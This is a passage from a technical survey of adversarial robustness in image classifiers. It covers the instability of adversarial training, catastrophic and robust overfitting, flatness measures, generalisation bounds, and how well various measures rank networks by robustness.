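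That conclusion does not hold after correcting for scale. In these networks, which have no biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so the derivative along the input equals the output. Their theory uses inputs of length 1, so a network that fits a label of 1 exactly must have a gradient of length at least 1 at that input, whatever its depth. The exponential gain can therefore apply only while the scores also shrink, which reduces the margin as well as the sensitivity.

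Outside the lazy regime, the starting weights are so small that training has to change them by a large factor. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for two-layer networks, P falls with width early in training, and in their MNIST experiments P was lower than under lazy training. But a network that starts with tiny weights also has tiny outputs at first, so the early-training result has the same problem of scale. Their main experiments also measure P rather than accuracy under attack. Von Berg and colleagues provide better evidence that width improves robustness. They found that wider networks needed larger attacks before their predictions changed.

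### Smooth training without robustness

In the two-pixel model, the Hessian depends only on the training pictures, so the solutions found by gradient descent and sign descent have exactly the same sharpness. Both methods bring the loss almost to zero. One solution is 25% more sensitive to an ℓ∞ attack, which can be seen from the weights but not from the loss curve or the curvature.

Ma and colleagues' runs with momentum allow a similar check, because momentum makes the update operator non-normal. Adding momentum of 0.9 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy at 1/255 only slightly, from 53.9% to 55.7%. It raised accuracy by 9 points on Imagenette and lowered it by 4 on Caltech101. A measure such as κ(V) would change in the same direction on all three datasets, but robustness did not.

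Clean accuracy does not help identify the more robust network either. In Ma and colleagues' comparison of SGD and Adam, the Adam networks had higher clean accuracy on six of the seven datasets, but on all six they were less robust to ℓ∞ attacks than the SGD networks.

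## Stability during adversarial training

Adversarial training is less stable than ordinary training. The attack depends on the current weights, so every weight update also changes the images the network trains on. A network can lose nearly all its robustness within a hundred training steps, or lose it slowly while its training loss continues to fall.

### Kinks in the adversarial loss

Consider a linear model with a single weight w and one training example, x = 1 with target 1. Under squared error the ordinary loss is (w − 1)², which is smooth. If an attacker can change x by up to 0.1, the loss becomes

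(|w − 1| + 0.1|w|)².

The gradient of the adversarial loss is −0.18 just below w = 1 and 0.22 just above it. It jumps because the attacker does the most damage by lowering x when the output is too low and by raising x when the output is too high. The loss has another kink at w = 0, where the gradient jumps from −2.2 to −1.8.

The loss is lowest at a kink at w = 1, where gradient descent with a fixed step size cannot settle. At η = 0.1, the weight oscillates across the kink by about 0.02 per step. Sharpness does not predict this oscillation, because the curvature on the two sides is 1.62 and 2.42, far below the stability threshold of 2/η = 20.

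*On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) identifies the same two sources of kinks more generally. One is a network that fits an example so well that its input gradient is nearly zero, which leaves the attack without a preferred direction. The other is a set of special weights, such as those near zero in linear regression. The paper proposes adding a little random noise to the weights and inputs during training, so that a step is unlikely to land close to a kink.

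### A linear classifier that never settles

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that adversarial training can fail to converge even for a linear classifier. They model training as a game in which the attacker and the classifier take turns choosing the best response to the other's last move.

Suppose a feature averages 0.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class, and the attacker can shift it by 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker lowers its average in the positive class to −0.2, so the best weight is now negative. The attacker then raises the average in the positive class to 0.4, which makes the best weight positive again, and the sign keeps flipping every round.

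This happens to every feature whose average is smaller than the attack limit. Balcan and colleagues show that with enough such features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier keeps relying on them, so its weights never converge. On artificial data, their adversarially trained classifier had perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

The game has a stable solution. If the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.1, its average is zero in both classes, so the best weight is zero. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the game gives the same classifier, which ignores all these fragile features. Minimising the worst-case loss directly also gives them zero weight. Direct minimisation is possible for a linear model because the worst attack has a simple formula.

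In practice, adversarial training recalculates the attack after each small weight update, not after refitting the whole classifier. In the example, each update would push the weight towards zero whether it was positive or negative, so the weight would stay in a band around zero that narrows as the learning rate falls. The non-convergence result therefore applies most directly to training that fits the model fully between attacks.

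### Catastrophic overfitting

Fast adversarial training saves computation by replacing multi-step PGD with a single step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It sometimes fails abruptly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network continued to resist the single-step attack. Pan repeated the run, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that the collapse took about 75 batches. The collapse occurred between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds.

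A single full-size step works only if the loss is roughly linear over that distance. Suppose that moving a picture s steps of 1/255 along the attack direction raises the loss by s − s²/8:

| Distance s | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

FGSM takes one step to s = 8, where the loss is no higher than at the start. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the peak loss at s = 4. A network can therefore withstand the attack used in training because its loss surface is curved, without being robust.

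In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found this kind of bending in a collapsed network. They attacked it with FGSM at many step sizes, and its accuracy was low at 2/255 but high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has adapted to particular perturbation sizes.

The result is gradient masking. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86% as robustness to ten-step PGD disappeared, so testing with the weak attack alone would have made the collapse look like an improvement. With three steps of 2/255, the weak attack could move each pixel by at most 6/255 from its starting point.

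In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which aims to keep the loss locally linear. If the loss is linear near a picture, its input gradient points the same way throughout that region, so GradAlign penalizes disagreement between gradients at different points within the perturbation limit. The two researchers also observed catastrophic overfitting in a single-layer convolutional network, so it does not require depth. GradAlign's drawback is that the penalty requires additional passes through the network, which single-step training is meant to avoid.

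SORA, Teymourian and colleagues' own method, changes the step size instead. It compares the slope of the loss along the attack direction at the start and end of a step. The new maximum step is α₀/(1 − v), up to a fixed ceiling, where α₀ is the base step and v is the end slope divided by the start slope. In the example above, the slope is 1 at s = 0 and 0.5 at s = 2, so v = 0.5 and the maximum step is 2/0.5 = 4, which is where the loss peaks. When the loss is almost linear, v is close to 1 and the maximum step reaches the ceiling. SORA averages v over recent batches and draws each pixel's step at random below the maximum. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA prevented the collapse across their datasets and architectures with one group of settings.

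### Warning before the collapse

Some measures change shortly before robustness disappears. Teymourian and colleagues track PertAlign, the cosine of the angle between the input gradients before and after the attack step. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For example, if the gradient is (1, 0) before the step and (1, 0.5) after it, PertAlign is 0.89. Single-step training already computes both gradients, so PertAlign adds almost no computation.

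In one run, PertAlign and a similar measure based on GradAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

Another early sign is the appearance of adversarial examples whose loss is lower after the attack than before. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls these examples "abnormal" and reports that a few appear before the collapse, and that a penalty discouraging them prevents it. In Teymourian and colleagues' run, however, the share of these examples changed later than PertAlign did.

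Pan reports a longer warning, in which the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD attack's direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness to PGD collapsed. Measures recorded once per epoch did not show this decline. Another of Pan's timelines, which compares weights saved 100 batches apart, fits the longer warning less well because the cosine was still 0.82 at the last healthy checkpoint. The slow decline appears in smoothed curves, and smoothing can make a sudden drop seem to start earlier than it did.

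All these warnings come from gradients with respect to the input, and the training loss gives almost none. Pan moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the current weights, recalculating the attack at each point. For six pairs of weights saved after the collapse, accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. A flat training loss along this path therefore does not indicate whether robustness has been lost.

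Margins help predict which images fail first. Pan followed 1,000 validation images through the collapse, and those that started with small margins tended to lose their robustness earlier. Images failed in a similar order in a second, independently trained network (rank correlation 0.48). But the margins did not give an earlier warning of the collapse itself.

The running average of the weights stayed robust throughout, with 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD. Pan's explanation, that averaging cancels random drift in the weights, fails as stated because the running average of a random walk also drifts, with about a third of the walk's variance. A simpler explanation is that the average responds slowly. Each batch multiplies the old average by 0.9995, so the latest 100 batches contribute only about 5% of it, and by the end of a collapse that takes 75 batches, the average has barely changed. In 4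 of 11 earlier benchmark runs that collapsed, the averaged network also collapsed, 6 to 24 epochs later.

Pan keeps the averaged weights as a backup and restores them when validation accuracy under PGD drops too far. This works only if the averaged weights stay robust for long enough during training, and it failed with plain FGSM training. Pan's base method also penalises differences between the network's scores on clean and attacked images. Half of its CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of the four runs with resets did, and their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.5%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with resets was 27.2%, slightly above that of a multi-step method that takes about twice as much computation.

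### Robust overfitting

Multi-step adversarial training usually avoids the sudden collapse, but after a certain point, robustness slowly declines on test images even as it continues to improve on training images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes both the collapse and the slower decline to the network forgetting features that several classes share.

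In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs using seven-step PGD at 8/255. The loss on adversarial test images began to rise soon after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 60. By the end of training, robust accuracy was 89.3% on the training set and 37.2% on the test set. Stopping at the epoch with the best robustness on held-out images gave a robust test accuracy of 45.4%. They found similar overfitting with every learning-rate schedule they tried.

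Flat minima could help here. The loss surface for test pictures differs somewhat from the surface for training pictures, so the lowest point of one is not exactly the lowest point of the other. If the training minimum is flat, a small mismatch does little harm. Stutz and colleagues therefore measured how much the loss on attacked pictures rises when the weights change:

flatness = adversarial loss at w + ν − adversarial loss at w.

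Both flatness measures use an attack that is recalculated after each change ν to the weights. The average-case measure averages over ten random changes, each up to half the size of a layer's weights. The worst-case measure uses a search for the most harmful ν, limited to 0.075% of the size of each layer's weights. Lower values mean a flatter minimum.

Because the limit on ν is relative to the size of each layer, rescaling the layers doesn't affect the measures. In the earlier two-weight network, raising every weight by 10% gives a product of 1.21 whether the weights are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). Rescaling does change the largest Hessian eigenvalue. It was 1,990 in the baseline network, 505 when Stutz and colleagues doubled the scale of the weights, and 7,936 when they halved it, although robustness stayed the same. They also found no correlation between this eigenvalue and robustness.

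Across all the networks, average-case flatness had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss on attacked test images, compared with 0.54 for worst-case flatness. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent and both flatness measures at the end of training for several methods.

| Training | Training set | Test set, final | Test set, early stopping | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
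| Baseline | 89.3 | 37.2 | 45.4 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Label smoothing | 92.0 | 38.8 | 46.0 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Weight averaging | 90.0 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| Entropy-SGD | 53.9 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| TRADES | 84.2 | 43.3 | 46.6 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 56.9 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Additional unlabelled pictures | 56.8 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

The correlation of 0.85 is with the loss, which also depends on how confident the network is in its mistakes. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be less confident, nearly halved average-case flatness but raised final robust accuracy by only 1.6 points. Confidence may therefore explain part of the correlation. Across the 19 methods that Stutz and colleagues tabulate, the rank correlation between average-case flatness and robust accuracy is about 0.72. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to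 find flat minima, produced the flattest of the 19 networks by the average-case measure, but that network was only the tenth most robust.

Much of the remaining relationship reflects how much each network had overfitted. Stutz and colleagues divided the methods into three groups by final robust accuracy. The best group averaged 45.7% and the worst 39.0%, with average-case flatness of 0.40 and 1.21. With early stopping, the two groups differed by less than a point (46.4% and 45.6%). The large difference in flatness at the end of training therefore corresponded to only a small difference in the best accuracy the groups could reach. Overfitting explains only part of the relationship, because early-stopped networks from the public leaderboard were both flatter and more robust than Stutz and colleagues' own.

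Within a single run, flatness decreased as test robustness fell, and early stopping selected flatter weights. But measuring flatness requires attacking the images again for each of the ten weight changes, which takes about ten times as much computation as measuring the adversarial loss directly. Flatness is mainly useful for explaining robust overfitting, not for replacing an attack.

### Perturbing and decorrelating the weights

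Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, seeks flat minima of the adversarial loss during training. It combines the perturbed inputs of adversarial training with the perturbed weights of SAM:

minimise over w the largest, over permitted v, of the average of [ the largest loss(x + δ, y; w + v) over permitted δ ].

In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, it raised final robust accuracy by 8.5 points over the baseline, but by only 1.0 point when both used early stopping, so most of its benefit there came from preventing late overfitting.

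In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) penalise correlations between weights instead. They start from a PAC-Bayesian bound, which uses the weights' tolerance to random noise to limit the gap between training error and error on new data. Earlier bounds of this kind assumed independent noise in each weight, whereas theirs allows correlations. Their bound becomes looser as the correlation matrix's spectral norm rises or its determinant falls. For two weights, both quantities equal 1 when the weights are uncorrelated, while a correlation of 0.8 gives a spectral norm of 1.8 and a determinant of 0.36.

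S2O estimates these correlations from the inputs to the last layer, on clean and adversarial images, and adds their magnitude to the training loss. This lengthens training by about 20%. The table gives accuracy (%) under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255, with TRADES as the baseline.

| | TRADES | With weight perturbation | With S2O | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.6 | 51.7 | 49.5 | 52.4 |
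| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 26.9 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 29.9 |

Weight perturbation alone gained 1.6 to 3.5 points, and S2O alone gained 0.7 to 1.4. Adding S2O to weight perturbation helped in two of the three cases and slightly lowered robustness in the other. Weaker attacks overstate S2O's benefit. With ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18, a moderate S2O penalty raised accuracy by 2.3 points under 20-step PGD but by 1.2 under the stronger AutoAttack. For a network also trained on a million generated images, the gain under AutoAttack was 0.4 points.

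The theory doesn't show that correlated weights cause poor robustness. In a PAC-Bayesian bound, the analyst chooses the noise, so it isn't a property of the network. Independent noise is always allowed and gives the tightest version of this bound, however correlated the network's weights are. The evidence for S2O therefore comes from its experiments.

### Algorithmic stability and the number of steps

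The other theory of robust overfitting uses stability with respect to the training data. Suppose two runs start from the same weights and process examples in the same order, but one of their n examples differs. If the final weights are always close, no single example had much influence, so the network should perform about as well on new data as on its training data.

Consider two training runs whose datasets of n examples differ in a single example. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough, the runs move apart only when they reach that example. With step size η and gradient norms of at most L, each such step adds at most 2ηL to the distance between them. This happens about T/n times in T steps, so the total separation is at most of order LηT/n.

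Kinks remove this protection. In the one-weight example with η = 0.1, suppose the two runs have weights of 0.999 and 1.001. Both use the same picture for the next step, but their gradients have opposite signs, so their next weights are about 1.017 and 0.979. The distance between the weights grows from 0.002 to 0.038.

Xing and colleagues show that for convex losses the separation in adversarial training is at most of order

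Lη√T + LηT/n.

The first term comes from the kinks, and it doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. With n = 50,000, T = 50,000, η = 0.01 and L = 1, it is 2.2, while the second term is 0.01. For at least one smooth convex loss, adversarial training does separate the runs this much, so a better proof could not remove the term in general. Taking n² steps of size 1/n^1.5 would keep both terms small and still train for long enough, but for CIFAR-10 this means 2.5 billion steps with a learning rate of about 0.00000009, which is impractical. An inaccurate attack adds another term to the upper bound, which also grows with the number of steps.

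Deep networks do not have convex losses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, apply a related theory by Xiao and colleagues that covers them. It allows the gradient to jump by up to J between nearby weights:

difference in gradients ≤ B × distance between the weights + J.

In the one-weight example the jump at w = 1 is 0.4. If G is the Lipschitz constant of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights, and the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/t, then

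gap between training and test loss ≤ 1/n + T × (2G² + nGJ)/((n − 1)B).

For large n, the part without J becomes small, but the part with J approaches TGJ/B, so the bound grows with every step however much data there is. This is consistent with robust overfitting getting worse late in training, but the bound is too loose to predict when that happens. If the network's outputs and their gradients both have Lipschitz constants of 1 with respect to the weights, Zhang and colleagues' formulas give G = 2, B = 3 and J of at least 2. The bound then rises by more than 1.3 per step. After ten steps it allows a gap of over 13, while guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. Their formula for J also stays above zero when the attack limit is zero, even though the clean loss is assumed to be smooth.

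Even a tight bound of this kind would limit only the gap between training and test robustness, not the level of robustness. An algorithm that returns the same weights whatever its data is perfectly stable and has no gap on average, but its network is useless. In Stutz and colleagues' results, the gap in robust accuracy was 40.9 points for TRADES and 12.5 for Entropy-SGD, yet TRADES was more robust on the test set. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 229 networks, methods that train for resistance to random perturbations generally had smaller gaps than adversarial training but were less robust to attacks.

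As Jin and colleagues raised the strength of S2O's penalty from zero to 0.3, the gap between training and test accuracy under PGD fell from 9.6 to 5.1 percentage points, but test accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.1% to 48.5% and then fell to 46.5%.

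## How well the measures rank networks by robustness

The experiments described so far mostly compare a few networks that differ in one respect, but a useful predictor would have to rank many networks that differ in several. Researchers have compared measures on this scale since 2019, mostly as predictors of errors on ordinary test images, but one large study covers robustness.

### Kendall's rank correlation

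These studies usually score a measure by Kendall's rank correlation, τ. It is the number of pairs of networks that the measure and robust accuracy rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Suppose a measure is meant to be higher for more robust networks, and five networks have these values:

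| Network | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Robust accuracy (%) | 40 | 44 | 42 | 50 | 47 |

Five networks form ten pairs. The measure orders eight of them correctly and gets B–C and D–E the wrong way round, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. τ depends only on the order, so it would still be 0.6 if network A had a robust accuracy of 4% instead of 40%. Five networks are too few to prove much, because 14 of the 120 possible orders give a τ of at least 0.6, and a random order would therefore do this well about 12% of the time.

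### Mixing ordinary and adversarially trained networks

In an early comparison between groups, *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports much larger input gradients in an undefended CIFAR-10 network than in an adversarially trained one. It suggests that small gradients are directly linked to robustness, but a difference between groups does not necessarily help rank the networks within either group.

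Suppose a measure ranks four ordinary networks and four adversarially trained ones. Within each group, it does no better than chance, ordering three of the six pairs correctly. If the measure is always higher for the adversarially trained networks, it also orders all 16 mixed pairs correctly. Over all 28 pairs, τ is then 16/28, or 0.57, although it is zero within each group. Even if the measure ranked both groups exactly backwards, τ would still be 0.14.

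In a large collection of networks, a measure that only separates those with adversarial training from those without has a τ of about 2p(1 − p), where p is the share with adversarial training. This is 0.5 when the two groups are the same size. A τ of 0.5 from a mixed collection may therefore reflect only which networks had adversarial training, which their developers already know.

### Comparisons on clean test error

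In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They varied seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser) and compared 40 measures with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on new images and on training images.

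A measure can score well by tracking a single setting. For example, one that perfectly identified a network's depth and otherwise guessed would have τ = 0.362 across all the networks. The researchers therefore also calculated τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, then averaged over the groups and the seven settings. This lowered the depth measure's score to 0.11.

Sharpness-based measures did best overall. Many norm-based measures did poorly, and the product of the layers' spectral norms had a strong negative correlation with the gap, which is the opposite of what the theory behind it suggests.

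Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) object in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that an average can hide complete failures. They scored 24 measures by their worst result over changes in width, depth, learning rate and training-set size, using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. No measure did better than chance, because each one always predicted the wrong direction for the effect of at least one change on the generalization gap. Most measures worked well when training-set size changed, but all of them were less reliable when width or depth changed. Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed, so their poor average in the earlier study did not mean that they failed everywhere.

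Both studies concern clean test error, and neither tested its networks against adversarial attacks. The success of sharpness in the 2019 study is therefore not evidence that it predicts adversarial robustness.

*Position* (2025), whose full title calls many generalisation measures fragile, points out that modest changes to a network's size, optimiser or stopping point usually have little effect on its clean performance. A measure that captures the causes of that performance should be similarly stable, and the paper proposes auditing measures for this stability.

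*In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues, 2021) tested measures that use only the singular values of trained weights. These included the spectral norm, the ratio of stable rank to condition number, and effective rank, which is high when the singular values are nearly equal. Some correlations with performance on clean data exceeded 0.9 in a public collection of networks that differ only in the number of channels per layer, but none exceeded 0.5 in another collection where the types of layer also vary. These measures may therefore be useful for comparing variants of one design but not for choosing between designs.

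In their own collection of networks, higher effective rank correlated with both higher test accuracy and a larger gap between training and test accuracy. So a measure that predicts a better result on one outcome can predict a worse result on another, which matters even more for robustness.

Direct evidence also indicates that clean generalisation and robustness need different predictors. A 2020 competition asked entrants to rank trained networks by their generalisation gap, and scored the entrants on tasks they had not seen. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) used the competition's 550 networks in *Input margins can predict generalization too* to test the input margin, which is the distance from a picture to the nearest decision boundary. They estimated it by dividing the difference between two classes' scores by the length of that difference's gradient. An ℓ2 attacker has to cover this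 distance to change a network's prediction, but the margin did not predict clean generalisation on most tasks.

The margin became a good predictor when measured only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most. The nearest boundary usually lies in some other direction, such as one that changes the border pixels of a handwritten digit, which are black in all the training images. An attacker can make such changes, though they never occur in ordinary test images.

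### A comparison of 1,344 networks

The largest comparison for robustness is by Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and varied eight settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18 and two wide ResNets |
| Training method | ordinary, standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART |
| Attack steps in training | 1, 10 |
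| Optimiser | SGD, adversarial weight perturbation |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256 |
| Data augmentation | with, without |
| Additional data | with, without |
| Early stopping | with, without |

MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images. The total of 1,344 networks is consistent with a full grid in which ordinary training has no attack steps to vary. If the grid was set up this way, 192 of the networks had ordinary training.

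Kim and colleagues calculated 17 measures on the training images and recalculated eight of them on attacked training images. They compared these with the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set, both measured under ten-step PGD. The gap ranged from 0 to 70 points.

They also calculated τ among only the networks whose average loss on attacked training images was at most 1.5, which excludes networks with little robustness. An appendix repeats the comparison with robust test accuracy as the target. The table gives τ for the main measures.

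| Measure | Gap, all networks | Gap, robust networks | Robust test accuracy, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on attacked training images | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.58 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.17 |
| Weight-gradient norm | 0.07 | −0.34 | 0.37 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
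| Local Lipschitz estimate | −0.23 | 0.04 | −0.40 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.50 | 0.32 |
| Sharpness | −0.07 | −0.26 | 0.18 |
| Sharpness, corrected for scale | 0.04 | −0.29 | 0.33 |
| Average-case flatness | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.42 |
| Noise tolerance on attacked images | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The path norm is the sum of the network's outputs when every weight is squared and every input is set to one. Boundary thickness measures how far an attack has to move an image through the region where the network is unsure of its class. The last row is 1/σ, where σ is the largest random noise in the weights that raises the error by less than 10 points. A high value therefore means a sharp minimum, although the paper's appendix describes the reverse.

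The product of spectral norms had no strong correlation with the gap under any condition. Mixing architectures can create or hide a correlation. The product of Frobenius norms, for example, correlated more strongly with the gap when Kim and colleagues held the architecture fixed, with τ rising from 0.18 to 0.37. Its logarithm is roughly 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and 140 to 200 for one of the wide ResNets, so in the full collection it mostly reflects the architecture.

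Removing the non-robust networks had the opposite effect on noise tolerance, whose correlation with the gap fell from 0.59 to 0.26. A network that already misclassifies nearly every attacked image can hardly do worse when noise disturbs its weights, so it looks extremely flat by this measure. Much of the original correlation came from the difference between such networks and the rest.

Boundary thickness had almost no correlation with the gap overall but predicted it well among networks trained with standard adversarial training. The study that proposed the measure had compared only networks of that kind.

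### Averages over settings

Kim and colleagues also used the averages that Jiang and colleagues introduced, and found them very unstable. For many measures, the standard deviation across groups was larger than the average. Some of this spread is unavoidable. When the networks in a group differ only in whether they use one attack step or ten, the group is a single pair, so τ is either 1 or −1. For this setting, one smoothness measure had an average of −0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.71, even though τ was −1 for about 85% of the pairs.

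Kim and colleagues prefer to fix one setting and calculate τ across all the others together. They argue that this handles Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. But their method still combines networks that differ in the other seven settings, whereas the older method calculates τ within each group. For example, noise tolerance keeps its correlation of 0.59 with the gap when the architecture is fixed, because robust and non-robust networks are still mixed, but the correlation drops to 0.30 when the number of attack steps is fixed.

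### Predicting the gap and predicting robust accuracy

A network with a larger robust generalisation gap can be more robust than one with a smaller gap, as the comparison of TRADES with Entropy-SGD showed. For example, an ordinary network that fails on every attacked image has a gap of zero.

The study's strongest result, a correlation of −0.78 between the loss on attacked training images and the gap, arises largely because the gap contains robust training accuracy, which that loss closely tracks. Kim and colleagues conclude that increasing the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalisation, and *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) repeats this conclusion. Yet a larger average margin on attacked training images went with both a larger gap (τ = 0.79) and higher robust test accuracy (0.60). Better evidence for the conclusion is that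 test robustness was highest when the training loss under attack was between 0.5 and 1.0, rather than when it was lowest.

The input gradient has the same ambiguity. Networks with larger input gradients had smaller gaps but slightly lower robust accuracy, so whether to prefer a large gradient depends on which of the two is used to choose networks.

As expected, networks with lower local Lipschitz estimates, meaning smoother networks, tend to have higher robust accuracy (correlation −0.40). Croce and colleagues found the same relationship on their leaderboard. The product of spectral norms also correlates negatively with robust accuracy, but at −0.15 it orders only about 57% of pairs correctly.

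Contrary to expectation, across all the networks, those with sharper minima on clean images tended to be more robust, and so did those with larger weight gradients. This is probably because adversarially trained networks are less confident, as with the two ResNets that Walter and colleagues compared.

The correlation for average-case flatness, the measure from *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, has the opposite sign to the one for sharpness. If Kim and colleagues kept the measure's original definition, in which low values mean flat minima, then flatter networks were more robust by this measure, as the original paper reported. So whether flatness goes with robustness depends on how flatness is measured, even within a single collection of networks.

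### Simple baselines

Kim and colleagues tested how much other measures add to the loss on attacked training images, which is already easy to obtain. Using only the robust networks, they started with this loss as the baseline in a linear regression and added one other measure at a time. The baseline alone explained at most 86% of the variance in the gap. Adding the input-gradient norm raised this to 91%, and adding the product of spectral norms instead raised it to 88%.

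Loss and input gradient combined had a correlation of τ = 0.81 with the gap, 0.05 higher than the loss alone (0.76). The paper reports a gain of 0.18 because it compares the combination with the input gradient alone. Among networks with nearly equal loss under attack, the input gradient still correlated more strongly with the gap than any other measure did, at −0.35.

They also fitted the regression on four fifths of the networks and tested it on the rest. On the held-out networks, the loss alone averaged τ = 0.72, and the best combination, which used four measures, averaged 0.82. But the held-out networks came from the same grid of settings as the networks used for fitting, so the test doesn't show how the formula would do on a new architecture or dataset.

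Robust accuracy was much harder to predict. The baseline explained at most 4% of its variance among the robust networks. Noise tolerance raised this to 48%, scale-corrected sharpness to 41%, the local Lipschitz estimate to 16%, the product of spectral norms to 14% and the input gradient to 9%. The flatness measures that mostly failed to predict the gap therefore explained the most variance in robust accuracy. Kim and colleagues calculated these figures on the same networks they used to fit the regression, and the figures don't show whether flatter or sharper networks were more robust.

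Noise tolerance also depends heavily on how the networks were trained. Its correlation with robust accuracy is 0.61 across all the networks but averages 0.29 when the training method is fixed and 0.08 when the number of attack steps is fixed.

The inverse margin on attacked training images had the steadiest correlation with robust accuracy, at 0.61 overall and 0.64 with the training method fixed. This measure is 1/γ², where γ is the margin that 10% of the images fall below. Squaring removes the sign, so a network with γ = −0.9 gets the same score as one with γ = 0.9. The score is highest when γ is near zero, which happens when the network resists the attack on about 90% of its training images. High scores therefore seem to identify networks that have learned to resist attacks without fitting the training set completely.

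Computing this measure, or any other that uses attacked training images, means attacking all 50,000 training images, five times as many as the test set contains. Such measures may help to explain robustness, but they don't save any computation over testing it. The best tabulated measure that needs no attack was the same inverse margin computed on clean images. Its correlation was 0.44, which means it put about 72% of pairs in the right order.

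The results rely on ten-step PGD. Kim and colleagues estimated that running AutoAttack on every network would have taken at least a year on six graphics processors. They compared the two attacks on 30 leaderboard networks, and the gaps agreed closely for all but two. Sharpness is the only main measure of the training step they tested; they left out the condition number and the spectral radius and non-normality of the update operator.

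### Ranking architectures

Other studies try to predict which architectures will be robust, often before training them. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) attacked networks from a public collection of 6,466 distinct architectures and compared the resulting rankings with the largest Hessian eigenvalue and measures based on the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the input.

*An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023) used the same data to test 15 measures that don't require full training. Jacobian-based measures had the highest correlations with clean and robust accuracy, particularly under the single-step FGSM attack, but so did simple baselines. A strong correlation under FGSM is weak evidence that a measure predicts robustness, because a network with catastrophic overfitting can resist FGSM and still fail against multi-step attacks.

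Clean accuracy is an obvious baseline for ranking networks by robustness. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) adversarially trained all 6,466 architectures and found that robust accuracy varied among them differently from clean accuracy. It concludes that a search for robust architectures should use robust accuracy. The architectures ranked similarly by robust accuracy on three datasets, so results from one dataset may predict the ranking on another better than a measure of the weights would.

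*ProARD* (2025) trains a small network to predict clean and robust accuracy from a description of the architecture. On 300 test architectures, its typical error for robust accuracy was 0.72 percentage points. This properly tests prediction, but only on variants that share one large trained network, and the predictor uses no measure of stability. Such a predictor can learn which designs do well under one training recipe, but it gives the same prediction for two networks with the same architecture even if they were trained with different optimisers.

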